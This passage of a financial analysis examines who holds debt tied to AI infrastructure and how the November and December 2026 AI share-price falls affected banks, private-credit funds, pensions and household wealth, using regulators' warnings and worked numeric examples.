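Nobody has published a full breakdown of who owns this debt, but official reports show which investors hold which kind:

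| Holder | What it holds | How it could pass on losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment-grade bond funds, insurers and pension funds | Mostly hyperscalers' bonds | Lower returns for savers, and sales if ratings fall |
| High-yield bond funds | Riskier bonds of developers and AI cloud companies | Investors withdraw money, and the fund has to sell |
| Life insurers | Long-term bonds and private loans, including riskier ones | Less capital to support payments to policyholders |
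| Private-credit funds and business development companies | Loans to developers, AI cloud companies and special purpose vehicles | Limits on withdrawals and fewer new loans |
| Banks | Direct loans, and loans to the funds and vehicles above | Stricter terms for other borrowers |

Business development companies are funds that lend mainly to small and medium-sized businesses. Many private-credit funds let investors withdraw only a limited amount each quarter. These limits keep the funds from being forced to sell assets in a rush, but investors who need their money have to wait or sell something else.

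The largest US bank groups had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-center developers, AI-related special purpose vehicles, private-credit funds and utilities. Much of that should be fairly safe. Suppose a private-credit fund makes $100 million of data-center loans using $60 million from investors and $40 million from a bank. If the loans lose 30% of their value, the investors lose half their money, but the bank gets everything back. The bank loses money only if the loans fall in value by more than 60%.

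Such losses would still affect other borrowers if the bank became more cautious. Direct-lending funds have also promised some companies money on demand. In a crisis, many companies could ask for it at once, while the funds' own investors wanted their money back.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators worldwide, put banks' direct lending and credit lines to private-credit funds at about $220 billion, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). The paper also gives commercial estimates of $270 billion to $500 billion. The wide range shows how little outsiders know about banks' links to these funds. These figures cover all private credit, not just loans for AI.

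In the IMF's October stress test, a severe shock to the whole economy left banks holding 22% of the world's banking assets with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. The test doesn't measure how many banks an AI bust alone would weaken. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reported that the Fed considered the US banking system sound and that US banks had capital near record levels.

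### Official warnings became stronger during 2026

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) focused mostly on future risks. It cited estimates that companies could spend more than $5 trillion on AI infrastructure over five years and raise about half of it from outside sources, mainly as debt. It warned that if they borrowed on that scale, a fall in AI share prices could cause losses on loans.

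The next spring, the IMF thought a slowdown in AI investment would hurt companies that relied on circular financing, but its staff judged the effect on financial stability "modest currently". By October, it listed an AI-driven market correction as one of three major risks, along with rising government bond yields and cyberattacks.

In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said stress was becoming more likely to spread from one area to another. Fed governor Michael Barr warned that this lack of transparency can make a sell-off worse, because investors who don't know where the losses are may sell everything that could be affected. The European Central Bank's vice president, Boris Vujcic, called for safeguards against risks from AI and government debt, according to Morningstar's *ECB Urges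 Overhauls to Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt* (2026).

Market professionals had become more worried too. In a New York Fed survey in September and October, 87% of 23 people named AI as a major risk to financial stability, up from 50% of 20 people in the spring. Both samples were small, and the question covered AI-driven cyberattacks and high share prices as well as debt.

None of these institutions predicted a crisis, but they worried mainly that an AI bust could coincide with other problems. Governments and central banks usually respond to a downturn by spending more or cutting interest rates, but in late 2026 government debt was high and the Fed was raising rates to reduce inflation. The IMF wanted regulators to limit borrowing and to set capital and concentration requirements for banks' exposure to AI and private credit.

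### From falling share prices to pensions and household spending

Many people own AI shares through an index fund in a retirement account. These funds usually put more money into companies with higher market values. Suppose ten AI companies make up 40% of an index of 500 companies. If their share prices fall 15% and the others stay the same, the index falls 6%. A fund with equal amounts in all 500 companies would lose only 0.3%.

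On December 4, the S&P 500 fell 1.5% even though more of its companies rose than fell, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Technology shares fell more than 3.8%, while health care and most other shares held up better, Xinhua reported.

A person with $120,000 in an S&P 500 fund loses $12,000 on paper if the index falls 10%. Someone 20 years from retirement may not change anything, but someone about to retire might work longer or spend less. In a traditional pension, the employer or the pension fund bears the loss first, because it has promised retirees a fixed income.

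Market losses can be large enough to affect the whole economy. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology shares, lost more than $4 trillion of market value in the week of November 16. If American households bore half the loss and cut their annual spending by three cents for each dollar they lost, both illustrative assumptions, they would spend $60 billion less a year, or about 0.2% of US output. But prices soon recovered part of the loss, and people usually react less to a fall that lasts only a week.

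Borrowing by investors can make a fall worse. Suppose a hedge fund has $100 million of its own money, borrows $200 million and buys $300 million of shares. If the shares fall 10%, they are worth $270 million, and the fund has only $70 million of its own money left. To get back to $2 of debt for each dollar of its own money, it has to sell $60 million of shares, which pushes prices down further.

The Bank of England had already found in July that such borrowing in stock markets had increased significantly, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). In November it found that some hedge funds had made the recent price swings larger by reducing their debt. It saw little effect outside the stock market, but warned that a more severe fall might also force investors to sell government bonds.

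### What caused the falls in November and December?

A correction is a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak. The Nasdaq Composite entered one on November 5, when it closed 11.9% below its October record. Faridi (2026), in *Sharp AI Stocks Sell-Off Leads To S&P 500 Correction*, reported on December 1 that the S&P 500 had also entered a correction and had lost its gains for the year. The S&P 500 probably entered it earlier, since the main US indexes reached seven-month lows on November 19.

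| | November 5 | December 4 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −4.4% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −5.5% | −2.4% |
| Nvidia | −9.3% | −7.8% |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 4.90% to 4.84% | 5.08% to 5.02% |

Journalists mainly blamed the November 5 fall on the midterm elections, in which voters had backed limits on data centers. The losses at chipmakers and power companies support this explanation, but the timing fits it less well, because the Dow Jones Industrial Average had risen 3% the day after the elections. Investors may have needed another day to work out what the results meant for data centers, or had other reasons to sell after a long rise.

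Interest rates don't explain the fall on either day, because Treasury yields went down. They better explain the weeks in between, when the ten-year yield rose from 4.84% to 5.08% and investors came to expect another Fed rate increase in December. The Bank of England also pointed to repeated changes in how much investors expected AI companies to earn.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 but had returned by early December, when senators questioned him about advanced chips that had ended up in China. Nvidia's shares fell on December 4 after the news site Semafor said the company would probably file its quarterly report late, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). A late filing can make investors doubt a company's accounts.

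But Nvidia's filing can't have been the only cause that day. Broadcom and AMD fell about as much as Nvidia, although they might have gained customers if Nvidia were in trouble. The report that OpenAI was missing its revenue target explains the wider fall better. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in one day in Tokyo. That day's weak US jobs figures can't have caused SoftBank's fall, because they were published hours after Tokyo trading ended.

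The jobs report probably helped other shares. Employers cut 6,000 more jobs in November than they added, which made investors expect fewer rate increases in 2027. Homebuilders' shares rose on hopes of cheaper mortgages.

### What kept working

Falling AI share prices tested the financial system in the autumn, but no hyperscaler or major AI developer had stopped paying its landlords or lenders by early December. The system's ability to cope with defaults was therefore still untested, as were the large guarantees in a crisis.

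Companies could still sell new shares. Anthropic completed its IPO on November 20, the same week that the Nasdaq's companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value. But that is only one listing, and an unusually popular one, so a weaker company might have had to wait.

Household spending showed no obvious damage either. Consumer sentiment improved in early December, and the grocer Kroger and the cosmetics chain Ulta Beauty raised their profit forecasts. But those forecasts came too soon to reflect the full effect of the autumn's losses.

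Government bonds gave savers little protection. On November 5, someone with $60,000 in an S&P 500 fund and $40,000 in ten-year Treasuries lost about $2,640 on the shares and gained around $190 on the bonds. The IMF had warned in the spring that bonds were becoming less reliable protection against falling shares, because supply shocks such as higher oil prices can hurt both at once.

Credit for companies outside AI remained available. Investment-grade spreads had barely changed in the months before the Fed's report, and high-yield spreads had risen slightly. That data ended on October 28, before the worst share-price falls. But in early November, companies outside AI were still paying much smaller concessions on new bonds than AI companies. On November 26, the Bank of England found that spillovers between markets had been limited.

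Private credit was under more strain. Blue Owl, Ares, Apollo, Blackstone and KKR had all limited withdrawals from some funds by the spring, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*. Funds were still limiting withdrawals in the autumn, and investors in business development companies were taking out more money than they put in. The withdrawals began well before AI shares fell, so AI losses probably didn't cause them. But the withdrawals left these funds with less money to lend to data centers.
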